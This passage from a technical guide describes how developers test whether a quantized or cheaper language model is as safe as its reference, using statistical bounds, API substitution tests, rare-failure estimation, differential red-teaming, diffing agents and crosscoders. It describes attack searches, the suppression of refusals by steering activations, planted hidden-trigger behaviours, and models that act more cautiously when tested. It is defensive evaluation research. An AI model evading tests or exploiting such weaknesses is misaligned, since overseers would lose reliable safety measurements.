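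If a model gives no unsafe answers on 1,000 test prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 unsafe answers for a service that receives 100,000 similar requests a month. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 prompts without a failure.

The rule also corrects a fault in the paired test. If no item flips, the standard error formula gives zero, so the variant would seem to pass at any margin, even though the true share of items that flip to unsafe could be as high as 3/*n*.

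With a few flips in each direction, the developer needs even more prompts. Suppose churn is 2 in 10,000 and the margin is 1 in 10,000. The sample-size formula from the previous section, with a 5% error level and 80% power, gives 2.49² × 0.0002 / 0.0001², or about 124,000 paired prompts. Only about 25 of them would flip. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would raise about 2,500 false alarms for each model, so people would have to check thousands of answers to find the few real failures.

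### Bounding the difference in failure rates

A developer could instead compare everything the two models might write, which doesn't require seeing any failures. For a given prompt, each model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The total variation distance between the models is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. It equals half the sum of the differences for individual answers. Here is an invented example with three possible answers:

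| Answer | Reference model | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 60% | 50% |
| "Sorry, no" | 36% | 45% |
| Harmful instructions | 4% | 5% |

The differences are 10, 9 and 1 points, so the distance is 10 points. The unsafe answers are one possible set, so the two failure rates can't differ by more than the distance. The same bound holds on average over any distribution of prompts. It requires no judge and holds for every definition of "unsafe". But the distance also counts harmless rewording, and in this example the failure rates differ by only 1 point.

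Total variation is hard to measure directly because a model can write far too many different answers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier. The developer has the reference model write answers, calculates the logarithm of each answer's probability under both models, and averages the difference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance:

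total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so the bound is weak for long answers. If the models differ by an average of 0.001 nats per token, their failure rates on one-token answers can differ by at most √0.0005, or 2.2 percentage points. Over 500 tokens, the divergence is 0.5 nats and the bound is √0.25, or 50 points. At 0.004 nats per token, the bound for a 500-token answer reaches 100 points and no longer limits the difference.

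The divergence over the whole answer would have to be below 0.00000002 nats to guarantee that failure rates differ by no more than 1 in 10,000. No ordinary quantized copy is likely to be that close to its original. The real difference may be far smaller than the bound, because the bound allows for the worst case, where all of the change makes answers less safe.

Even a tight bound would apply only to the distribution of prompts that the developer sampled. Two models could give completely different answers to one prompt in 10,000 and still have an average total variation distance of 0.0001, but an attacker who found that prompt could use it every time.

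### A sequential test of behavioural shift

Comparing safety scores instead of whole answers avoids counting harmless rewording as a change. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares scores one batch of prompts at a time and stops once it has enough evidence of a change. A scoring program rates each model's answers from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches to tell the two models' scores apart.

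The test works like a series of bets that the models differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, where the baseline model's answer scores *b* and the other model's scores *b′*, the test multiplies the wealth by:

(1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b′*)) / e<sup>ε</sup>

The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference the auditor will accept. Richter and colleagues measure the difference as the biggest gap in the average value of *φ* that any network of the permitted kind could produce. If the true gap is no more than ε, the numerator of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e<sup>ε</sup>. The wealth therefore can't grow on average, so it is an e-value like those in the previous section. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. The 5% limit on false alarms covers the whole series of bets, however often the auditor checks the result.

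In one experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them and saved ten checkpoints of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama 3 8B checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further from the original. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

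Choosing the tolerance is harder, because it isn't measured in failure rates. The researchers set one tolerance at 0.0038, the distance a change in sampling settings alone produced in Llama 3. At low tolerances, and with up to 4,000 prompts per version, the test flagged all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. In a separate translation experiment, it nearly always distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model after 100 samples, but none of these variants was a quantized copy.

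These counts apply to changes that affect many answers. If a variant's only new failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, most runs of 1,000 prompts will give the test no evidence of it. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

The false-alarm guarantee is also the wrong one for a safety claim, because it limits how often the test flags an acceptable model but not how often it misses a harmful one. A developer could reverse the bet so that the wealth grows only on evidence that the variant is safe enough. For a 2-point margin, one such rule multiplies the wealth by 1.008 when an item doesn't flip, by 0.608 when it flips to unsafe and by 1.408 when it flips to safe. If the variant is worse by the margin or more, the wealth can't grow on average, so reaching 20 is evidence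 of non-inferiority. An equally safe variant with 4% churn would need roughly 660 prompts. For the margin of 1 in 10,000 above, a similar rule would need about 130,000, so testing for rare failures still takes many prompts with betting.

### Detecting a quantized model behind an interface

Customers who use a model through a company's API can't inspect its weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could save money by secretly substituting a smaller or heavily quantized model. Researchers have developed tests that detect such substitutions using only the model's answers.

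In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the interface and from a trusted copy of the model. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the two models probably differ. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is the average number of matches within the first set plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets.

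With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization and watermarking. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals. The team tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

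*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the trusted copy, scores these and the service's answer by how predictable their tokens are under the copy, and records where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts.

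The table compares the two tests with a limit of 100 answers from the service. Each figure is the detection rate, averaged over cases in which the provider sends anywhere from none to all of its traffic to the quantized copy.

| Quantized copy | Rank test | Token-matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
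| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests allow a 5% false-alarm rate, so a score near 0.05 is no better than chance. At this budget, the rank test could not distinguish the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma from the originals.

Both tests compare samples without controlling the random choices that produced them. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes them from checks that give both models the same sampling seed. Using the same seed removes much of the random variation but requires knowing how the provider samples.

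Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. By averaging over repeated requests, they could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, but the method can't show what changed or whether the change matters. It also requires the provider to reveal log probabilities, as 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace did.

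Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, as rounding did for outputs A and B in the example at the start. Over 23 days, they collected three answers a day to each of five such prompts per service and found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, the replacement of Mistral 7B with a different model. The controlled experiments for both methods used fine-tuned, pruned and randomly altered models, so they don't show how well either method detects quantization.

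### Why detecting change does not certify its absence

A finding of no change, like a non-significant result from McNemar's test, may only mean that the test was too weak, as happened with the 8-bit copies. Some tests also miss certain differences no matter how much data they use. The token-matching test compares how often each token appears at each position, but ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "never comply" half the time and "always refuse" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "always comply" and "never refuse". The two models use each word at each position with the same frequency, so the measured distance is zero even though their answers have opposite meanings.

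Gao and colleagues mainly used passages from Wikipedia as prompts, and Zhu and colleagues mainly used ordinary conversations. A variant could match its reference on both kinds of prompt and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

Finding a change doesn't show that it is harmful either. Developers know that a quantized copy differs from its original, and a sensitive enough test will always confirm it. These methods are more useful after release, for checking that a service still runs the exact variant whose safety the developer tested. If they detect a change then, the developer has reason to repeat the safety tests.

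### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Rare failures can come from unusual prompts, or from unusual answers to prompts that a model normally refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, putting 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Two models that tie on a single-answer test can therefore differ under repeated attempts. Some of the answers counted as harmful may be judge errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if no answer were harmful.

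To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations to suppress refusals, and sampled from that instead. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated failure rate = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under the original / probability under the unsafe version)

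For example, suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The original's estimated failure rate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers estimated rates of about this size from 500 samples, and the results generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. A developer with the weights of both the reference and the variant could estimate each model's failure rate this way and compare the results prompt by prompt.

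Some of the estimates are much smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those directly. By the rule of three, 10,000 samples without a harmful answer only show that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The rates also depend heavily on how the request is worded. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% after an ordinary rephrasing.

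In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the unusual prompts. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict that of the worst prompt in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold, where *Q*(*n*) is the probability of a harmful answer that only one prompt in *n* exceeds.

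Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. The exponent for the rarer prompts is two thirds of the first. If this pattern continues with each tenfold step, one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 10<sup>−2.67</sup> (0.2%) chance, and one in 100,000 has at least a 10<sup>−1.78</sup> (1.7%) chance. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

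Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on Claude models, using generated prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest chance of a harmful output from any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples.

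Forecasts that can be off by a factor of ten are too imprecise to show that a variant fails at most 1.25 times as often as its reference. They could still give a useful warning if the variant's worst-case risk grew much faster with the number of prompts than the reference's did.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the real requests come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest values already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Past traffic may be a reasonable guide to ordinary use, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model. A directed search for failures doesn't need test prompts that match real requests, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others that do occur.

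## Differential red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. In differential red-teaming, testers look for prompts that the reference model answers safely and the cheaper variant answers unsafely, whereas in ordinary red-teaming they look for any prompt that makes a model answer unsafely.

Let *r*(*x*) be the chance that the reference answers prompt *x* unsafely, and *v*(*x*) the chance that the variant does. The search looks for prompts that maximize *v*(*x*) − *r*(*x*). A prompt that both models answer unsafely 90% of the time scores zero, however serious the failure, because the variant is no worse than the reference. A prompt that the reference answers unsafely 5% of the time and the variant 80% of the time scores 75 percentage points.

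### From compilers to language models

The idea comes from software engineering. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) ran randomly generated C programs through several compilers. A disagreement between compilers suggested a bug, so nobody had to work out the correct result in advance. McKeeman discarded tests that crashed a compiler used only for comparison, since the aim was not to find that compiler's bugs. Some disagreements were false alarms, because the C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler.

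Engineers later applied the method to two versions of the same program. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes this practice at Google. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) proposed a guided search for an input that makes two related programs behave differently. It notes that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve it for every pair of programs. A search that finds no such input therefore doesn't prove that two programs behave alike.

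Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, searched for images that a classifier and its compressed copy label differently. Three quantized copies listed in the paper each disagreed with their originals on at most 0.62% of the test images. The search altered an image step by step, favouring changes that increased the difference between the two models' outputs. Across 21 pairs, which included pruned and distilled models, it found a disagreement from every starting image, after about 25 queries on average. Disagreements can therefore be easy to find even when the two models rarely disagree on a fixed test set.

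Like a fixed test suite, a differential search of language models needs a judge, because two models rarely write the same text. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) automated the search for harmful replies from a single model. One model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier picked out the harmful replies. A differential search sends each question to two target models.

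### An agent that compares two models

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described "diffing agents", which are language models that look for differences between two other models. An agent works as follows:

1. It sends both models a seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku, and then explores other subjects.
2. It asks for up to five answers from each model at a time, to see how much each model varies by itself.
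3. When it notices a pattern, it writes a hypothesis stating what the difference is and when it occurs.
4. It tests the hypothesis on new prompts, including some chosen to prove it wrong.
5. After at most ten turns, it reports the difference with its evidence, or reports that it found none.

The instructions tell the agent to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The agent sees only the models' final answers, not their reasoning. The models don't remember earlier messages, so this version can't find failures that build up over a conversation.

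The team ran the agent from 50 different seed prompts on several pairs of Gemini models. Many of the differences it highlighted were trivial, such as one model often naming its story heroes "Elias Thorne". But the agent also reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused potentially unsafe requests, while 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied. A safety comparison needs findings like this, but the team only spot-checked its results and didn't measure how often 2.5 Flash-Lite complied. A developer of a cheaper variant could narrow the agent's goal to finding prompts that the reference refuses and the variant answers.

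Google DeepMind also tested the agent on cases with known answers. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. The team expects that having a separate agent validate each hypothesis would further reduce false reports.

To plant a difference between the models, the team gave one of them a hidden instruction that applied only when a prompt matched a certain trigger. The instruction was to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or write in British English. The seven triggers differed in how many of the 50 seeds they matched. For example, all 50 were written in English, four mentioned an animal and none contained spelling errors. A report earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half a point for identifying the trigger, but only a quarter point for either if its description was too narrow.

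The agent often solved these puzzles fully or in part, but it was better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. A missed trigger matters for a safety comparison because a developer who knows that a variant sometimes gives dangerous answers, but not when, can't tell how many users will see them or whether a repair has worked.

The next experiment tested whether access to the second model helped. The planted changes were subtler, such as making answers about 10% longer or switching between two and four spaces of indentation in Python code. An agent that could query both models almost always scored higher than one that could query only the altered model. In one case, the agent with both models noticed the changed indentation but not its trigger, which was the mention of an animal. The single-model agent reported that the model called nearly every dog and cat in its stories "Barnaby". That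 may well be true, but the unaltered model might do the same. Red-teaming a variant alone has the same weakness because it can't separate faults that compression introduced from faults that the reference already had.

The agent failed to discover that other researchers had fine-tuned a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user is a woman. It instead reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, plainer answers and, on safety-critical questions, no longer pointed out that it was an AI. These differences appeared to be real. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to side effects of the fine-tuning, which were easier to notice than the assumption.

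### Looking for differences in collected answers

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same Gemma model, suggests that the prompts were also part of the problem. It compared two methods that need only the models' answers. Both methods generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and a judge checked the hypotheses on 500 others.

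In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences into hypotheses. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. A third model reads all the answers, and the autoencoder shows which features are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Unlike the methods in the next section, this method doesn't require access to the internals of the two models being compared.

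The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language model's descriptions were easier to use. The language model described a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice as giving "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. One hypothesis from the autoencoder was that the Qwen model used more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions.

Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on how often the behaviour appeared and how often it then correctly identified the model. The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the held-out prompts but was right every time. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers applied to 82.6%. A developer who ranked the differences by frequency would put harmful advice near the bottom.

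Neither method found the assumption about the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model did make this assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They collected 200 answers per prompt to these 57 from each model, and both the original and the fine-tuned model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time. Google DeepMind's agent could write its own prompts, but it had ten turns and nothing directed it to ask about weddings. A search could also miss that a variant has stopped refusing requests on one narrow subject.

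*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on avoiding false findings. A language model proposes a difference between two models based on their answers to one set of prompts. A judge then scores how well each answer to other prompts fits that description, without knowing which model wrote it. A statistical correction aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported. To test the method, the team gave a model 36 personas, one at a time, and repeated each test four times. The method recovered the persona in every run, at a cost of about 9 cents per hypothesis. However, these personas affected many kinds of answer, and according to the paper, the method may miss rare or adversarial failures.

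Its results show that whether a distilled model looks safer can depend on the reference model. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rejected harmful ideas more consistently than the Llama base model did. Base models get little or no safety training, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding that a distilled model was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from.

### Searching categories of request

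A search that works on single prompts can produce text that no ordinary user would write. McKeeman's colleagues similarly complained that bugs found with random programs would never bother a customer.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, searches instead for categories of request, such as "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles". One model proposes categories and another writes realistic requests that fit them. The target model answers, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a principle such as "the assistant should not be racist". A filter identifies requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, so the search favours innocent ones.

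The team used two search algorithms. One trains the category-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for categories that produce bad answers. The other keeps a pool of the worst cases so far, prompts a language model to describe what they have in common, and tries variations on that description. Across seven models and 12 principles, both found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries, and the second algorithm tended to find them faster. For example, predictions of AI ruling humanity were much more likely when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

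Rahn and colleagues searched one model at a time, but a developer could run the same search on a pair by scoring each category on the variant's average violation minus the reference's. The result would be a readable description of a weakness that covers many possible requests. The developer could confirm the weakness with new requests from that category, then add the category to the fixed test suite as a slice. Nobody has yet shown how well this works for compressed models.

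### False differences from selection

Any search that keeps the prompts with the largest gaps will also keep lucky accidents. Suppose the two models are identical, and each answers every prompt unsafely 10% of the time. The developer sends 1,000 prompts to both and collects one answer from each. On average, the results are:

| | Variant safe | Variant unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reference safe | 810 | 90 |
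| Reference unsafe | 90 | 10 |

The search would report 90 prompts on which only the variant failed, although the models don't differ at all. The 90 prompts on which only the reference model failed are a warning sign, but a search that looks only for prompts where the variant alone fails never reports them.

Collecting more answers during the search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With five answers from each model, about five of the 1,000 prompts would still get at least three unsafe answers from the variant and none from the reference.

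The remedy is to collect fresh answers from both models after the search and ignore the answers used to select the prompts. Suppose the developer collects 20 new answers per model for each prompt and confirms a prompt only if at least eight of the variant's answers are unsafe and the reference's rate is clearly lower. If the models are identical, there is less than a 4% chance that any of the 90 prompts will be confirmed. A prompt on which the variant fails 60% of the time will produce at least eight unsafe answers 98% of the time. The fresh answers also give a less biased estimate of a real gap, which the search tends to exaggerate.

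Fresh answers don't correct a biased judge, because the judge can make the same mistake again. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a safe behaviour, specific to Claude 2.1, that two different judges often labelled as harmful. If a variant has a quirk like this, the search will favour it because it looks like success. A person therefore has to read the confirmed cases.

### Equal effort and adapted attacks

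A comparison of two models' weaknesses is fair only if the search for them is equally thorough on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attack methods that gave one method 392 tries at each request and the other only one. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Giving the variant 392 tries and the reference one would therefore produce attack success rates of 98% and 1% even if the models were identical.

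Equal red-teaming effort can mean equal tries or equal spending, and these differ when the variant is cheaper. If the variant costs a fifth as much per answer, a budget that buys 1,000 tries on the reference buys 5,000 on the variant. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success on either model, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against the reference and a more than 99% chance against the variant. A developer should report both comparisons, because a variant that is equally robust per try can still be easier to break on the same budget.

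Time is the natural unit for measuring human red-teamers' effort. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the number of prompts per hour with which each person triggered a violation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and improvement. A developer could compare the reference and the variant this way, using the same testers for both and varying which model each tester attacks first, because testers improve with practice.

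Red-teamers also have to adapt their attacks to each model. Replaying only attacks that already worked on the reference can make the variant look safer than it is. Suppose the reference answers each of 100 prompts unsafely 10% of the time, and red-teamers saved each prompt after it produced one unsafe answer. If they replayed each prompt once on an identical variant, it would fail on about ten and seem 90% safer. Replaying the prompts on the reference too would correct that error, but the test would still miss weaknesses that only the variant has.

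Replaying old attacks can also make the variant look more dangerous than it is. Developers often train a model to refuse the attacks that people have found. If the reference has had this training and a smaller sibling hasn't, the sibling will do much worse on the old attacks, even if new attacks work equally well on both.

In a fairer design, the developer runs a separate search against each model with the same budget. The developer then pools the prompts and collects fresh answers to all of them from both models.

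### What dividing inputs mean for worst-case claims

*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a tool called PrecisionDiff to show that a search can usually find inputs that a model answers safely at one precision but not at another. A developer should therefore not claim that a quantized copy is at least as safe as its original on every possible input. Checking every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> different prompts of 100 tokens.

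The adversary claim is weaker and can still be true despite this result, because it compares how often an attacker succeeds against each model. Suppose a determined attacker tries the same 1,000 requests on both models and can get harmful answers to 50 from the reference and 50 from the variant, but only ten requests succeed against both. Each model then fails on 40 requests that the other handles safely, yet both have a failure rate of 5%.

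Offering both models would still help the attacker, who could send each request to whichever model answers it. Together they would give harmful answers to 90 requests, or 9%. A developer who adds a variant to a service that already includes the reference should therefore also measure how many requests get a harmful answer from at least one of them.

An input that the two models handle differently matters more if it is easy to find and someone is likely to type it. An ordinary question of this kind is a problem for any service, but a string of meaningless characters that takes hours of computing to find has almost no effect on ordinary users. Such a string matters more when the variant's weights are public, because attackers can then search for as long as they like.

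### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search that finds no confirmed difference is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a real one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the strength of that evidence. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the search reports a failure when the variant is unacceptably worse, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one when the variant is acceptable. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the variant is unacceptable by:

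(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, the odds of a problem fall to a ninth of what they were. A developer who started with a 50% chance of a problem would now put it at 10%. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark meant to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

If *q*₀ were 85%, the same unsuccessful search would lower the chance of a problem only from 50% to 40%. A red team that can break almost any model therefore does little to distinguish acceptable variants from unacceptable ones, unless it compares how hard each model was to break.

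The number of prompts can also overstate the evidence. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur counts a second trial only when the attack restarts from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

The developer can estimate *q*₁ by planting a known difference in a copy of the variant and giving it to searchers who don't know what has changed. For example, the developer could train the copy to answer one type of request that the reference refuses. The developer can estimate *q*₀ from searches on pairs it already considers equally safe, such as two copies of the reference.

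These estimates need many runs. Suppose 18 of 20 searches find the planted difference, and two of 20 searches on identical models report a false one. The measured rates are 90% and 10%, but with so few runs the true rates could plausibly be 72% and 28%. A search that finds nothing would then reduce the odds of a problem by a factor of 2.5 instead of nine.

The planted difference also has to resemble the failure the developer is worried about. A model that replies in French is much easier to catch than one that has stopped refusing a few requests, and a copy rounded to 2 bits may be so badly damaged that any search would find the damage. The developer should first check that the planted behaviour appears on prompts designed to trigger it, as Kempf and colleagues did with the wedding question. If the real variant behaves more cautiously when it detects a test and the planted copy doesn't, the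 estimate of *q*₁ will be too high.

Planting failures that occur at different rates shows how rare a failure the searchers can find. If they usually catch a failure that affects one request in 20 but miss one that affects one in 500, finding nothing in the real variant is good evidence against the common failure but almost no evidence against the rare one.

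## Comparing the models' internals with crosscoders and other diffing methods

The methods so far compare two models' outputs. A developer who has the weights of both can also compare the numbers the models compute while producing those outputs, which might reveal a weakness before anyone finds a prompt that triggers it. This kind of model diffing resembles code review in which a programmer reads only the lines that have changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

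At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because models seem to store concepts as directions that combine many numbers. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Kempf and colleagues used to sort answers, looks for these directions. It learns a dictionary of many thousands of features, each with its own direction. It is called sparse because only a few features are active on any given token, and it rebuilds the token's activations by adding those few up. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most, such as requests for harmful instructions.

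### How a crosscoder works

Training a separate autoencoder on each model and comparing the two dictionaries is unreliable because dictionaries vary too much between training runs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same model, changing only the random seed. Fewer than 4% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in another.

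A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in October 2024, learns a single dictionary for both models. The models read the same text, and the developer records their activations at one layer, *a*<sub>R</sub> for the reference and *a*<sub>V</sub> for the variant. An encoder combines the two lists into one activity level for each feature:

*f* = ReLU(*E*<sub>R</sub>*a*<sub>R</sub> + *E*<sub>V</sub>*a*<sub>V</sub> + *b*)

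Here *E*<sub>R</sub> and *E*<sub>V</sub> are matrices of learned weights, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild each model's activations from the same activity levels. Each decoder has its own direction *d* for every feature *i*, and its own offset *c*:

*â*<sub>R</sub> = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>R,i</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>

*â*<sub>V</sub> = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>V,i</sub> + *c*<sub>V</sub>

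Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise:

|*a*<sub>R</sub> − *â*<sub>R</sub>|² + |*a*<sub>V</sub> − *â*<sub>V</sub>|² + λ Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(|*d*<sub>R,i</sub>| + |*d*<sub>V,i</sub>|)

The squared terms are the reconstruction error for each model. The last term, known as the L1 penalty, keeps the code sparse. It makes each active feature cost more the more active it is and the longer its two directions are, and λ sets how heavily this cost counts. If only one model uses a feature, training can save on the penalty by shrinking the other model's direction to zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone:

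relative decoder norm = |*d*<sub>V,i</sub>| / (|*d*<sub>R,i</sub>| + |*d*<sub>V,i</sub>|)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. A value near 0 labels it specific to the reference, and a value near 1 specific to the variant. Here is an invented example in which each model has only two activations:

| Feature | Direction in reference | Length | Direction in variant | Length | Relative norm | Label |
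|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.0 | Specific to variant |

If feature 1 has an activity level of 2 on some token and feature 2 a level of 1, the decoders rebuild the reference's activations as (6, 8) and the variant's as (8, 8), ignoring the offsets.

Feature 1 counts as shared even though its direction differs slightly between the models. Lindsey and colleagues found that most shared features pointed the same way in both of their models, but a few thousand had directions that were nearly unrelated or even opposed. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. A developer therefore has to compare the directions of shared features as well as their lengths.

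Anthropic compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from, using a dictionary of 1 million features. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model. Some of these model-specific features made sense, but most had no obvious meaning. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

### Features that only look new

Many features that seemed specific to one model were artifacts of the L1 penalty. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model. They describe two ways the penalty can cause this mislabelling.

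Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a direction that one model does use. Suppose a concept with an activity level of 1 adds 0.2 to the reference's activations and 0.3 to the variant's, and λ is 0.4. For each model, training finds the length *u* that minimises (true strength − *u*)² + 0.4*u*. This length is 0.2 less than the true strength, but never below zero, so the reference's direction gets a length of 0 and the variant's gets 0.1. The relative norm is then 1.0, although the true strengths would give 0.6. Strengths of 0.20 and 0.21 would also give 1.0, so a small rounding error could make a weak feature look new in a quantized copy.

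In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. If both directions have length 1 and the activity level is 3, one shared feature adds a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features add 3 × 1 each, for the same total, so the penalty does not push training toward the shared one. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one labelled base-only and the other chat-only, that pointed in almost the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different texts, so some may reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept.

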